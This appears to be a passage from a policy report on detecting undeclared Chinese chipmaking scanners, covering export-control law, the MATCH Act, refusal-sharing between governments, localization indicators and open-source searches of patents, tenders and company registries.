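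The same rule records a request from exporters for the government to publish the names of companies developing Chinese chipmaking equipment, which the Bureau supported. Publishing names helps honest sellers, who can't check every buyer themselves, but it also warns the named companies that they need another way to buy. An investigator still following a company's orders would want its name kept off the list for a while.

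Article 4 of the EU regulation is narrower. It covers unlisted goods that are or may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or their missiles, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military goods exported illegally. If the authority tells the exporter that the goods may have such a purpose, the exporter needs a licence. An exporter who is aware of the purpose must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the reporting duty to exporters who only suspect it. Making chips or scanners is not one of the listed purposes, so a European firm could knowingly sell unlisted glass to a Chinese scanner builder without having to report it, unless there was a military link. The regulation also lets member states add national controls, as the Netherlands has done, and other members may apply those controls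 to their own exporters.

A foreign direct product rule extends American law to foreign-made goods. The Bureau's 2024 text describes these rules as targeted at particular combinations of goods, destinations and users. For chipmaking equipment, the rule depends on whether the machine is a listed type, whether American technology or software was used to make it or an essential component such as a chip, and whether it is going to China or a designated company. Because every modern machine contains chips, the American technology test excludes very little. But the 2024 rule exempts exports from a group of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands, so it mainly affects equipment from places such as Singapore, Malaysia and South Korea.

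Under the rule, software keys that unlock a machine or renew its licence now also require the same permission as the machine itself. An application for a key shows that the applicant has a machine and what the applicant wants to use it for.

### The MATCH Act and the law in December 2026

According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the US Commerce Department has not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since December 2024. Congress has taken the lead with the MATCH Act. Members introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 and a committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026).

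As introduced, the bill would ban exports of DUV scanners to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, Washington would extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies, ending the exemption for the Netherlands and Japan. The House draft applies to chipmaking equipment "and components therefor", so it includes parts.

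The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, whose approval was the last one needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, expects the final vote before the holiday recess. If the 150-day deadline for allies runs from a signature in late December, it would fall in late May 2027.

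Negotiators softened a provision of the bill that would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. According to Faisal, the companies would now have to ask for American permission instead. This is clearly better for a searcher, whatever it does to Chinese output. Each request would probably have to identify the machine and the plant, so together the requests would form a partial register of immersion scanners in China, which the EUV registry does not cover. The benefit depends on officials granting some requests, because ASML will stop applying if they refuse them all.

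The Dutch government has tightened its own rules several times since 2023 but rejects the American bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill goes "way too far" and that if it passes, the Dutch will ask Washington "to not enforce it" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Four days later, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers (Xinhua, 2026, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*).

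### Sharing refusals between governments

A builder who needs mirrors, lasers and coating machines will approach sellers in several countries, and each government sees only the export licence applications it receives. Nuclear exporters faced this problem first. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought much of the equipment for its nuclear weapons programme as ordinary industrial goods from many suppliers. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments, agreed on guidelines for exporting such dual-use goods.

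A member that refuses a licence for one of these goods notifies the others. For the next three years, no member should approve an essentially identical sale without first consulting the government that refused the licence. That government has no veto, but the buyer can't simply move on to a less careful country. Officials in every member state also learn from these notices who is trying to buy what. After A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed in 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade and encouraged companies to report suspicious enquiries, including ones that never led to a licence application.

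Governments have only limited arrangements for sharing refusals of export licences for lithography goods. Wassenaar members report most refusals for civilian goods in aggregate, twice a year, and have no duty to consult one another. EU governments notify one another of refusals and consult before approving a sale identical to one refused in the past three years, but Japan and the United States are outside that system. EU notices about glass for a scanner builder would also be rare, because the glass seldom needs a licence.

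An equivalent reporting system for scanners would need at least Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Austria, because the makers of the key optics and mask machines are there. Members would have to report refused enquiries as well as refused licences, since Zeiss turns away customers without asking any government. They would also have to match reports by specification, because a search by buyer would have missed the intermediaries behind the Shenzhen prototype. Two requests for half-metre blanks with the same unusual working temperature would stand out even if they came from different buyers. Reports would have to circulate within weeks, since a buyer refused in one country can place an order in another the same month.

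Secrecy would be harder to keep than in the nuclear case. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and receives its notices. If a treaty led by the United States and China, like the one Scher and colleagues propose, shared lithography refusals with every party, a suspected builder would learn which of its orders had attracted attention. The treaty's technical body would have to hold the reports and release only conclusions. Companies would also hesitate to send customer details to a system that their foreign competitors' governments can read.

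### The dispute over controlling more parts

SemiAnalysis argued for component controls in 2023. It pointed out that the deal between the three governments left out parts, servicing, mask tools and resist. It also warned that suppliers such as Zeiss were expanding in China through joint ventures, from which know-how could reach SMEE. It argued that without limits on parts, China could reconfigure the machines it had and develop its own faster.

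Fedasiuk and Torres agree that controls should reach vital components but would leave them for later legislation. They first want limits based on what a machine can do, a presumption that any advanced scanner bound for China will be refused, and an end to servicing. They put these first because China buys far more scanners than it builds. They estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion scanners from ASML in 2024, whereas China's own makers planned between five and 17 for 2026. Assembling a scanner from parts is also much slower than buying one. This order makes sense for limiting how many chips China makes, but it is the wrong order for finding undeclared machines, because a home-built scanner appears on export forms only as parts, never as a finished machine.

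The commercial objection to tighter export controls is that ASML could lose substantial sales. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk, and according to 葉, analysts at JP Morgan think the bill could cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent. These figures mostly cover whole machines and servicing. A licence requirement for low-expansion glass or mirror coaters would cost much less, though telescope and satellite builders would face more paperwork.

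Friction with allies is more serious for a searcher, since allies hold nearly all the useful records. Maros Sefcovic, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination "on an equal footing". A government that feels coerced can follow the law and share nothing. If the Zeiss lenses in Yuliangsheng's scanners came from China's second-hand market, European licensing worked as intended but did not show where the goods ended up, although Sefcovic also said that Europe's controls have no leakage. American law applies to resales inside China of goods under its jurisdiction, but the parties to an auction in Shenzhen seem unlikely to apply to Washington for a license.

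ASML warns that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking, a warning that 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026) also relays. CNAS replies that "that ship has sailed" because Beijing has wanted its own machines for over a decade. It argues that cutting off foreign tools and maintenance would slow China down by forcing its few lithography engineers to choose between repairing old machines and building new ones. CNAS is probably right about Beijing's intentions, which the six-year effort in Shenzhen supports. But CNAS is addressing how fast China can build scanners, and even if controls slow that work, they move purchases from foreign sellers to domestic ones, whose orders don't appear in licence files.

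Buyers also react before a rule takes effect. Fedasiuk and Torres write that delays in the Dutch controls gave Chinese firms two years to stockpile. The MATCH Act's 150 days could give them another chance. No licence rule would cover purchases in those months, but customs offices and suppliers could record them, and what Chinese firms rush to buy would show which parts they can't yet make. Once a ban is in force, some buyers will turn to intermediaries, as the Shenzhen team did. For finding machines, supplier reports therefore suit glass, coaters and lasers better than bans do, and refusals are best kept for the few parts that nobody else can supply. Governments that want to slow China down will prefer to refuse more, but each refusal they announce in advance means they will receive fewer applications to learn from.

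## What to watch when a country makes its own scanner parts

A builder who can't buy a part abroad may learn to make it, and then no foreign seller has an order to report. Suppose a programme buys parts from n foreign sellers, and each independently has a chance p of reporting the order. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each seller independently has a 10 per cent chance of making a report, the chance of at least one report is 88 per cent with twenty sellers, 41 per cent with five and 10 per cent with one. Localization, the replacement of foreign parts and machines with domestic ones, reduces the number of sellers who might report. The real chances are probably lower than these figures, because sellers in one country follow the same rules and tend to stay silent together.

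Builders usually replace the easy parts first. Searchers lose little when a country starts making its own pumps or frames, because the foreign sellers had hundreds of customers and no reason to notice one of them. Searchers lose more when the country later makes its own lenses, mirrors and lasers. Purchase records can therefore look useful for years and then stop being useful quite quickly.

### What a fall in imports can mean

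Imports of a scanner part may fall because the programme has ended, or because the builder now makes the part itself, is drawing on a stockpile, or is buying through a new intermediary.

| Explanation | Pattern in the imports | Pattern inside the country |
|---|---|---|
| The programme has ended | All the parts stop at about the same time | Parts makers shrink or find other customers |
| The builder makes the parts at home | One part stops at a time, often after a few small orders for comparison | Parts makers grow and buy more machines and materials |
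| The builder is using up a stockpile | A surge, then a sudden drop | Little change, and imports resume later |
| The orders have moved to an intermediary | The same specification appears under another buyer's name | Little change |

The fall is weak evidence about any particular programme if it comes in the months after a rule that favours domestic tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that export restrictions give Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy domestic tools and help develop them. Since the end of 2025 Beijing has also required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese firms.

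If a searcher knows roughly how many scanners a builder delivers, the ratio of imported parts to scanners is a better guide than the imports alone. For example, if Aishengna's machines depend on a Japanese part, Japanese sales of that part should roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2027, in line with Aishengna's planned output. If deliveries rise and sales don't, the company has a stockpile, a hidden buyer or a Chinese supplier. If both fall, the programme is probably in trouble.

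American intelligence on North Korea had relied largely on counting imports, Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News. But Kemp and the security consultant Joshua Pollack found evidence that North Korea had begun making parts for uranium centrifuges itself, which would not show up in import counts. They searched its journals, research reports and patents for signs such as changes at a steelworks to produce unusually strong steel. To choose among thousands of sites, they noted where its leaders travelled and which workers the state honoured.

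Kemp said that no single finding was significant, but that many findings consistent in timing and purpose showed a growing capability. Some of the findings showed only laboratory work. The method could therefore suggest that North Korea no longer needed foreign sellers, but it couldn't replace the import count as a measure of how fast the programme was growing.

### What a localization rate counts

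Chinese chip plants bought 35 per cent of their equipment from Chinese makers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share was above 40 per cent for etching and for depositing thin films, 25 per cent for measurement, and 18 per cent for lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography equipment was for older chips and for packaging, the step that encloses finished chips.

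The 18 per cent is a share of what the plants bought, so it doesn't show how much of each machine is Chinese. A Yuliangsheng scanner with a Zeiss lens would count as a domestic machine. A purchase also doesn't mean that the plant uses the machine. An executive told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE scanner that had stood in a client's plant for a year without working properly.

Companies also quote localization rates for single machines, and these depend on what the company counts. *厚度决定速度* (王, 2026) gives two Chinese brokerage estimates of how a scanner's value divides among its main parts. One gives the projection optics 33 per cent, the light source 20 per cent and the wafer stages 15 per cent. The other gives 24, 15 and 12 per cent. A Chinese scanner with only those three parts imported would be 32 or 49 per cent domestic by value, but could easily be more than 90 per cent domestic by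 number of parts.

Neither count covers a supplier's own suppliers, so a lens from one of the optics firms that The China Project examined can count as domestic even when its glass is German or Japanese. The rates also don't show which machines made the part or whether it performs as well as the one it replaced.

SMEE's claims show how loosely companies use these numbers. At SEMICON China in March 2026, it promoted "100 percent in-house lithography technology", according to City News Service's *Chip Firms Signal 'Localized Supply Chain' at SEMICON China 2026* (2026). In November, according to DIGITIMES, it claimed 90 per cent local sourcing. Both could be true if the first refers to design and the second to parts. To get a usable figure, an inspector should ask for a list of the foreign parts and who makes each one.

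### Which scanner parts China makes

Huawei appears to be building up a Chinese supplier of projection lenses for immersion scanners. TrendForce reports that Huawei's investment arm, Habo, and a fund Huawei backs have invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes very precise optics. The Chinese crystal maker Castech, which has named both ASML and Huawei as customers, spun Zhiqi off in 2022. Yuliangsheng's reported use of Zeiss lenses suggests that Zhiqi's are not ready. If Yuliangsheng keeps delivering scanners after the supply of used Zeiss lenses should have run out, it has probably switched suppliers.

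The Changchun Institute of Optics and related firms can supply EUV collector mirrors and their multilayer coatings, according to 王. But Reuters' sources blamed the lack of mirrors like Zeiss's for much of the Shenzhen prototype's lag, so a domestic supplier's mirrors evidently aren't always good enough.

Beijing RSLaser is China's main maker of lasers for DUV scanners. It shipped the country's first high-power excimer laser in 2018 and has a 193-nanometre prototype for scanners of the 90- and 65-nanometre generations, according to Tom's Hardware. Immersion scanners need a much better laser. Cymer, Gigaphoton and the American firm Coherent still hold more than 80 per cent of the market for 193-nanometre lasers.

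Less is public about the other parts. EqualOcean's *Deep Dive*, a profile of SMEE, names Beijing U-Precision as SMEE's supplier of twin wafer stages, which let a scanner measure one wafer while it exposes another. That doesn't show that the stages are accurate enough for multipatterning. The reports on Yuliangsheng and Aishengna don't identify who makes the unit that feeds water under the lens and removes it. Orders for that unit's pumps and filters would be a poor sign of scanner production, because every chip plant buys similar ones.

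The evidence on Japanese parts is inconsistent. In 2025 TrendForce reported that most of Yuliangsheng's components were Chinese and that the company was trying to replace the rest. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components for the new immersion scanners come from Japan, and that delays at "local suppliers" have held 2026 output to about five machines. But in its article on Aishengna, it says nobody knows what Japanese equipment, if any, the machines contain. "Local" could mean Japanese or Chinese. A foreign searcher could get a fair estimate of Aishengna's output from the late suppliers' order books if those suppliers are Japanese, but would have no such record if they are Chinese.

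China lags most in resist. Chinese firms supply less than 1 per cent of the resist for DUV scanners and have barely begun research on EUV resist, according to the AI Futures Project. The chairman of the Chinese resist maker Xuzhou B&C expects mass production of the most advanced kinds to take five years. Resist is applied to each wafer and isn't part of the scanner, so even a wholly Chinese EUV scanner might need a continuing supply from abroad.

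EUV resist is one of the better things to watch. If each coating takes about two millilitres, a thousand wafers with 20 EUV layers use 40 litres, while a laboratory that coats ten wafers a week uses about one litre a year. Resist also spoils within months to about a year, so it is much harder to stockpile than mask blanks. It is a weaker indicator at the start of a programme, because ordinary electron-beam resists also react to EUV light and would be good enough for the first test patterns.

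### The Langdao light source

Langdao Silex, the start-up behind the 15-watt EUV source demonstrated in October 2026, was founded in 2024 and grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. Its source fires a laser at droplets of tin, as ASML's does.

Most of what is known about the source comes from Langdao itself. According to 王, staff at its stand at an industrial fair said that 90 per cent of the parts are Chinese and estimated that mass production is three to five years away. EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026) describes a product page that lists a 1,000-watt laser and over 100 hours of continuous running, but nobody has confirmed that this is the machine shown at the fair. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, told Jo that state-backed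 projects are under pressure to show results, which is another reason to treat the 90 per cent as a sales figure.

王 divides an EUV light source into five parts: the laser, the tin-droplet generator, the collector mirror, the vacuum system, and the software for control and simulation. Langdao concentrates on the laser, the droplets and the software, and can buy the rest from Chinese firms. ASML gets its vacuum equipment from Edwards and Pfeiffer, but those companies have so many other customers that an order from Langdao would hardly have stood out. Zeiss wouldn't have sold it a collector. A domestic share of 90 per cent may therefore have deprived searchers of very little evidence, depending on which parts make up the other 10 per cent.

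The laser matters more. Langdao's 1,000-watt laser is far weaker than those that export lists cover. The company would need a much stronger one for chip production, and ordering it abroad would be a good sign that it was moving beyond laboratory sources. But some Chinese groups are working on designs that don't need a carbon dioxide laser. Lin Nan's team in Shanghai uses a solid-state laser and turns 3.42 per cent of its energy into usable EUV light. A commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent, and the team believes its design could approach 6, according to Zhang (2025), a report on the news site TMTPost. If the design succeeds, monitoring carbon dioxide lasers like Trumpf's would miss it, just as it would miss discharge sources.

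Langdao intends to sell its sources, so Chinese laboratories may soon not need to order them from abroad. An agreement could require Langdao to report its buyers instead.

### The machines that make the parts

When a part disappears from trade because a country now makes its own, a searcher can look one step further up the supply chain, at the machines and materials needed to make it. Nuclear inspectors already do this. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Indicators of Clandestine Production of Highly Enriched Uranium Using Gas Centrifuges* lists special steels and magnets, good computer-controlled machine tools, and the instruments for checking centrifuge parts.

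In 1987 Iraq bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company whose machines form the thin-walled precision tubes that centrifuges need, according to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*. H+H then supplied Iraq's centrifuge programme with equipment, components and expertise. In 1994 a German court convicted senior H+H officials of breaking export laws. Investigators of scanner programmes should therefore check who is buying shares in small European and Japanese firms that make coating, polishing or measuring machines. Many governments already review such purchases for security reasons.

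The table estimates how long each sign will stay useful, counting from late 2026. The estimates for machines are rough because they are based mainly on how far Chinese firms have replaced similar chip equipment.

| What to watch | What it shows | Useful life |
|---|---|---|
| Large precision sputter coaters | Someone is preparing to coat mirrors | 1 to 3 years |
| Ion-beam figuring machines | Someone is correcting mirrors or lenses to high accuracy | 3 to 5 years |
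| Interferometers accurate to a fraction of a nanometre | Someone can check such mirrors or lenses | 5 to 10 years |
| Molybdenum and silicon for mirror films | Almost nothing | None |
| EUV resist and its ingredients | Someone is exposing wafers with EUV light | 5 years or more |
| Parts makers' hiring, land and new plants | Someone expects to sell more parts | As long as the records stay public |

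Coaters will be useful to watch for the shortest time because Chinese firms are strongest in thin-film equipment, although coating a curved mirror for EUV light is harder than coating a wafer. Among the machines, interferometers should stay useful to watch the longest, because Chinese firms supply a smaller share of measuring equipment.

High-purity raw materials are mostly poor indicators that a country is building scanners. A half-metre mirror with 50 molybdenum films carries about 0.3 grams of the metal. Even if the coater wastes 99 per cent of the molybdenum, one mirror takes only 30 grams. China also mines more molybdenum, tin and fluorspar, the mineral used to make calcium fluoride crystals, than any other country. It lacks some of the skill to purify and process these materials, but foreigners can seldom observe whether a Chinese refinery has acquired it.

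Looking further up the supply chain gives the searcher earlier notice but brings in more innocent buyers. China can also learn to make the coater itself, and the searcher then has to look at the coater's parts.

Signs of growth among Chinese parts makers stay useful as China makes more of its own parts, because these companies have to hire and build more. Nikkei Asia reported that two suppliers of chip equipment components, Gopptix and Fortune Precision, were expanding next to SMIC's plants in Beijing. But both could be growing for reasons unrelated to scanners, such as demand for other chipmaking tools. Naura, which makes etching and deposition machines, sold 27 billion yuan of equipment in the first nine months of 2025, more than four times its sales in all of 2020.

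Expansion is stronger evidence of scanner production at a firm that makes lithography optics or wafer stages and little else. An inspector can compare the firm's capacity with the number of scanners the country has declared. If a lens maker trains polishers and equips clean rooms for 40 lenses a year while the country declares 20 scanners, the inspector should ask who will buy the other 20. New buildings and staff probably come one to three years before the extra lenses, so the inspector can ask before the scanners exist.

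### How far the centrifuge precedent applies

Kemp's wider work on centrifuges casts doubt on the value of watching purchases at all. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the kind of uranium that bombs need. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every state can build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. Kemp drew on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on declassified American and British studies, and also found that small centrifuge plants are extremely hard to detect.

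According to Jenkins in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thirteen of the twenty states built enrichment plants without outside help. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) counts fourteen states that built them with minimal resources. According to a passage from Kemp in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year, fits in a school cafeteria, and might cost $20 million.

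*Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* takes nearly the opposite view from Kemp on the programmes that have caused the most worry. It states that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea lacked the ability to make centrifuges and relied on illicit and questionable purchases abroad. Kemp's claim is about what states could do, but what these four did matters more to a searcher. A programme in a hurry buys parts it could eventually make, as the Shenzhen team did with its second-hand parts. Tracking purchases can therefore reveal a rushed programme but miss one that takes the time to make its own parts.

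Scanners are also much harder to build than centrifuges. A simple centrifuge has about a hundred parts and an EUV scanner about 100,000. A country that could make all but one in ten thousand of the parts engineers might need would almost certainly have everything for the centrifuge, but it would lack about six parts for the scanner, even leaving out the 40,000 bolts. Australia's centrifuge programme had three to six researchers in its first three years, whereas more than 3,000 people reportedly work on China's EUV effort. A project with that many people and suppliers is hard to hide, even if it buys nothing abroad.

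Poor performance also matters more for a scanner than for a centrifuge. A state with bad centrifuges can build more of them and still get bomb-grade uranium. Extra scanners can make up for slow exposure, but not for a blurred image or bad overlay. According to Jenkins, Kemp accepts that controls can keep states from building high-performance centrifuges. A low-performance EUV scanner can't print advanced chips.

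Kemp's argument applies better to immersion scanners, particularly as time passes. Centrifuges became easy to make because the design stayed the same while ordinary industry improved. Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that the technological barrier disappeared slowly in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the remaining difficulty, which seems to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq, is running a research programme. China has no such difficulty. The ASML immersion scanner that Yuliangsheng's machine resembles dates from 2008, and an agreement that limits computing power could leave that old design useful for decades. The lens and the laser are still hard for China to make, but once its firms can make both, building an immersion scanner will require few foreign orders that a searcher could find.

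## Searching patents, papers, tenders and company records

Chinese lithography firms that stop buying parts abroad still have to register companies, hire staff, win contracts and protect their inventions. Most of this leaves public records that a searcher can read without help from a supplier or a government. But the records are spread across dozens of databases, nearly all in Chinese, and most entries that mention a lithography machine have nothing to do with an undeclared one.

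### How to run the search

The searcher starts with a list of organisations, which for China would include SMEE, Yuliangsheng and its parent SiCarrier, Huawei, the state optics institutes in Changchun and Shanghai, the Harbin Institute of Technology, and the firms that make lenses, lasers and wafer stages. The searcher collects company registrations, patents, papers, tenders, job adverts and land records for each, then looks for people, addresses and owners that appear under more than one organisation. Each link adds organisations to the list, and the search repeats until the new ones have no plausible connection with scanners.

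Companies are easier to match across records than people. Every Chinese company has an 18-character registration code that stays the same even if the company changes its name, whereas many researchers share a name. Asia Times places the former ASML engineer Lin Nan at the Shanghai Institute of Optics and Fine Mechanics, while Tom's Hardware calls Lin a professor at Beihang University in Beijing. Lin may hold both posts, or one report may have confused two people. Comparing co-authors and email addresses usually settles such questions.

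Each item needs both the date of the event and the date it became public, which can be years apart. It also needs a saved copy, because pages disappear, as the 2023 post about SMEE's 28-nanometre machine did. The table shows what each type of record is good for.

| Record | What it can establish | Main weakness | Usual delay before it is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Founding date, owners, promised capital, address | The stated line of business is often vague | Days to weeks |
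| Tender or contract notice | Buyer, seller, price, often the specification | Secret purchases and many private ones never appear | Days to weeks |
| Patent | Inventors, employer, method | The inventors need not have built anything | Up to 18 months |
| Scientific paper | Measured results, authors, funders | The authors choose what to leave out | Months to a year or more |
| Job advert | Skills wanted, place of work | An ambitious advert costs little | None |
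| Land sale or environmental report | Site, size, sometimes a list of equipment | It describes the building better than the machines | Weeks to months |
| Company announcement | What the company wants others to believe | It may be a boast | None |

Reliability depends mostly on what the writer would lose by getting it wrong. A false price in a state contract can lead to an audit, whereas exaggerating at a trade fair may attract investors. Repetition adds nothing if every report goes back to the same source. Several outlets named Aishengna within days in July 2026, but, as Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* points out, they were all repeating a Reuters report (Potkin, 2026) that relied on one anonymous person for the name. The searcher should log all of them as one item.

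### What company records could have shown about Aishengna

Aishengna, which builds immersion scanners, had been on the company register for almost three years when Reuters named it. Only the description of what the company does came from an anonymous source, and the rest came from records. Its two state shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, according to The Straits Times' version of the story. Corporate and recruitment records also list Aishengna and Yuliangsheng at the same Shanghai address.

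In 2024 Aishengna's registration alone would have looked odd but proved little. The company had no website, and its registered capital was seven times Yuliangsheng's. But registered capital is the amount that shareholders promise to pay in, which may be far more than the company has in the bank, and many large Chinese state companies publish nothing.

The address became a useful lead in September 2025, when the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng scanner. A search for other companies at Yuliangsheng's address would have found Aishengna. Tracing Yuliangsheng's owners would have led to Shenzhen instead, because its parent, SiCarrier, is a Shenzhen firm with money from the Shenzhen government, while both of Aishengna's shareholders are in Shanghai.

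SMEE's ownership records offered a second way to find Aishengna. TMTPost's *Shanghai Micro Electronics Wins Lithography Machine Contract* (2025), citing the company database Tianyancha, lists Shanghai Electric Group among SMEE's shareholders. Judging by its name, this shareholder belongs to the same state group as Aishengna's. That group owns a great many companies, so the link would have been useless by itself, but a company that shared an owner with one scanner maker and an address with another would have stood out.

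Someone who followed both routes could have shortlisted Aishengna in the autumn of 2025, up to ten months before the first press report of its scanners. This assumes that the shared address was already on record, and Reuters doesn't say when it first appeared. A shared address can also have an innocent explanation, such as a registration agent giving one office as the address of hundreds of firms. The recruitment records make that less likely here, because a company has to tell applicants where to turn up, even if nobody works at its registered address.

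The next step would have been to track staff numbers through the annual reports that Chinese companies file, which usually state how many employees they insure. According to Reuters' source, Aishengna took in teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. If the filings reflected those moves, Yuliangsheng's number would have fallen as Aishengna's rose. Earlier coverage had pointed to Yuliangsheng, according to The Next Web's *China's homegrown DUV chip tool now has a name*, so anyone who counted only that company's staff might have thought the programme was shrinking when it was about to start production.

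An investigator could have used the records to work out which company to ask about, but not to establish that Aishengna was building scanners, how many it planned or whether they worked. Asking a human source about a named company is much easier than asking who in China is building scanners.

Changes of ownership can also make later evidence easier to interpret. SMEE moved its business in scanners for chip packaging to a new firm, AMIES, in 2025. TrendForce's *China's Lithography Push* (2026) reports that registry data then showed SMEE ceasing to be a shareholder in a subsidiary, Shanghai Weiyao Industrial, and AMIES becoming its only shareholder. An SMEE order for optics or an advert for lens designers could easily have been for packaging machines before the split, but is now more likely to concern scanners that print the chips themselves.

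### How a contract notice settled the SMEE rumour

The notice of SMEE's contract appeared on the China Government Procurement Network, the state's website for public purchases, in the last week of December 2025. It listed the seller, the price and a code, and described the goods as one step-and-scan lithography machine. Shares in Zhangjiang Hi-Tech, whose subsidiary owns part of SMEE, rose more than 8 per cent that afternoon before closing up 4.81 per cent.

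The price and the purchasing method, as well as the "800" in the model number, fed the rumour that this was the 28-nanometre machine. TrendForce's *China's SMEE Reportedly Wins RMB 110M Lithography Tool Contract Amid Domestic Push* (2025) explains that most tenders for lithography equipment are worth from a few million to a few tens of millions of yuan, so 110 million suggested an unusual machine. The science ministry had also bought it from a single source, which the rules normally allow only when nobody else can supply the goods.

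The specification ruled it out. The machine uses 248-nanometre light, and the resolution formula used in export controls gives a limit for that wavelength. Even with the lowest possible K, 0.25, and the widest dry lens, which has a numerical aperture of 0.93, the smallest feature is

0.25 × 248 ÷ 0.93 ≈ 67 nanometres

The stated resolution is 110 nanometres, nearly three times as coarse as an immersion scanner's 38 nanometres. Splitting the pattern across several masks wouldn't make the rumour credible, because an overlay error of 15 nanometres would be 40 per cent of the width of a 38-nanometre line.

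In September 2024 China's industry ministry published a list of new domestic equipment that it wanted buyers to adopt. In *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a discussion on a forum for defence hobbyists, justinlee and PopularScience compared the tender with the list's entry for a 248-nanometre scanner. Both gave a resolution of 110 nanometres, but the overlay improved from 25 nanometres in the list to 15 in the tender. The forum is a weak source, but anyone can check these figures. The comparison suggests that the ministry bought an improved version of a machine already on the list.

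That list had also caused a false alarm. Its entry for a 193-nanometre scanner gave a resolution of 65 nanometres and an overlay of 8 nanometres, and some people online claimed that China had an 8-nanometre lithography machine. 海峡都市报's *国产光刻机“套刻≤8nm”意味着什么* (2024), an article in a Fujian newspaper, explained that the 8 nanometres referred only to overlay. A searcher who checks wavelength, resolution and overlay first can dismiss most such stories within minutes.

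The price and the code are less useful. TMTPost gives the price as 109.99985 million yuan, 150 yuan short of 110 million, so SMEE probably fitted its offer to a budget ceiling. If so, the price shows what the ministry could spend but little about the machine. The code, zycgr22011903, may simply identify the buyer, because its letters match the initials of the Chinese phrase for "central government purchaser". TrendForce calls it a confidential project code and takes it as a sign of strategic importance. Searching for other notices with the same code would show which reading is right.

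The contract is good evidence that SMEE could sell a 248-nanometre scanner in 2025, and Tom's Hardware treats it as a useful indicator of what SMEE can make to production standard. The contract is weaker evidence that SMEE had nothing better. China's procurement law doesn't apply to purchases that involve state secrets, so a ministry buying a secret immersion scanner would have no reason to post a notice.

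Smaller tenders are useful for finding suppliers. A contract on Shanghai's government procurement site shows that Shanghai University agreed to pay a company in Shaanxi province 1.515 million yuan for one desktop EUV source, to be delivered within 270 days. The source is plainly laboratory equipment, at about a seventieth of the price of SMEE's machine. But the contract gives the name, address and telephone number of a Chinese maker of EUV sources that no foreign supplier or customs office would have had reason to report. Investigators can then look for that company's other customers.

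Universities also publish specifications before they choose a seller. Fudan University's November 2025 tender file for a lithography machine has a separate chapter of technical requirements. Many other notices are irrelevant. BidsFactory's *Announcement of Bid Evaluation Results for Exposure Machine (Exposure) Procurement* (2026) is a machine-translated notice for an "exposure machine" with the letters BOE in its tender number. BOE is China's largest maker of display panels, which are also made with exposure machines.

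### What patents and papers reveal

A patent names its inventors and their employer and must explain the invention well enough for a specialist to repeat it. Lin Nan's eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months therefore showed which technical approach the group was taking and who was working on it. In a December 2024 paper, according to Asia Times, Lin and colleagues argued that solid-state lasers could replace carbon dioxide lasers because they are compact and efficient. The group's test platform fires a solid-state laser at a solid piece of tin instead of at droplets.

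Commentary on patents needs checking against the patents. Asia Times quotes a Chinese writer, Qiu Yanfang, as saying that Lin's route sidesteps ASML's "rare-gas discharge" method and more than 2,000 of ASML's patents. But ASML's production source uses a laser, as Qiu correctly says a few lines later. Asia Times also says it is unclear whether Lin is connected with the Shenzhen prototype, and this can't be determined from the patents.

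Patent offices, including China's, normally publish an application 18 months after filing, unless the applicant asks for earlier publication. For example, Asia Business Daily's *China Claims "Deep Ultraviolet Lithography Equipment Represents a Significant Technological Leap"* relays a newspaper report that SMEE applied in March 2023 for a patent on an EUV light generator and lithography equipment, and that the application came to light on 10 September 2024.

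The delay hides most of the work of a group that is growing fast. If its total number of applications doubles every D months, the share that outsiders can see is

2^(−18/D)

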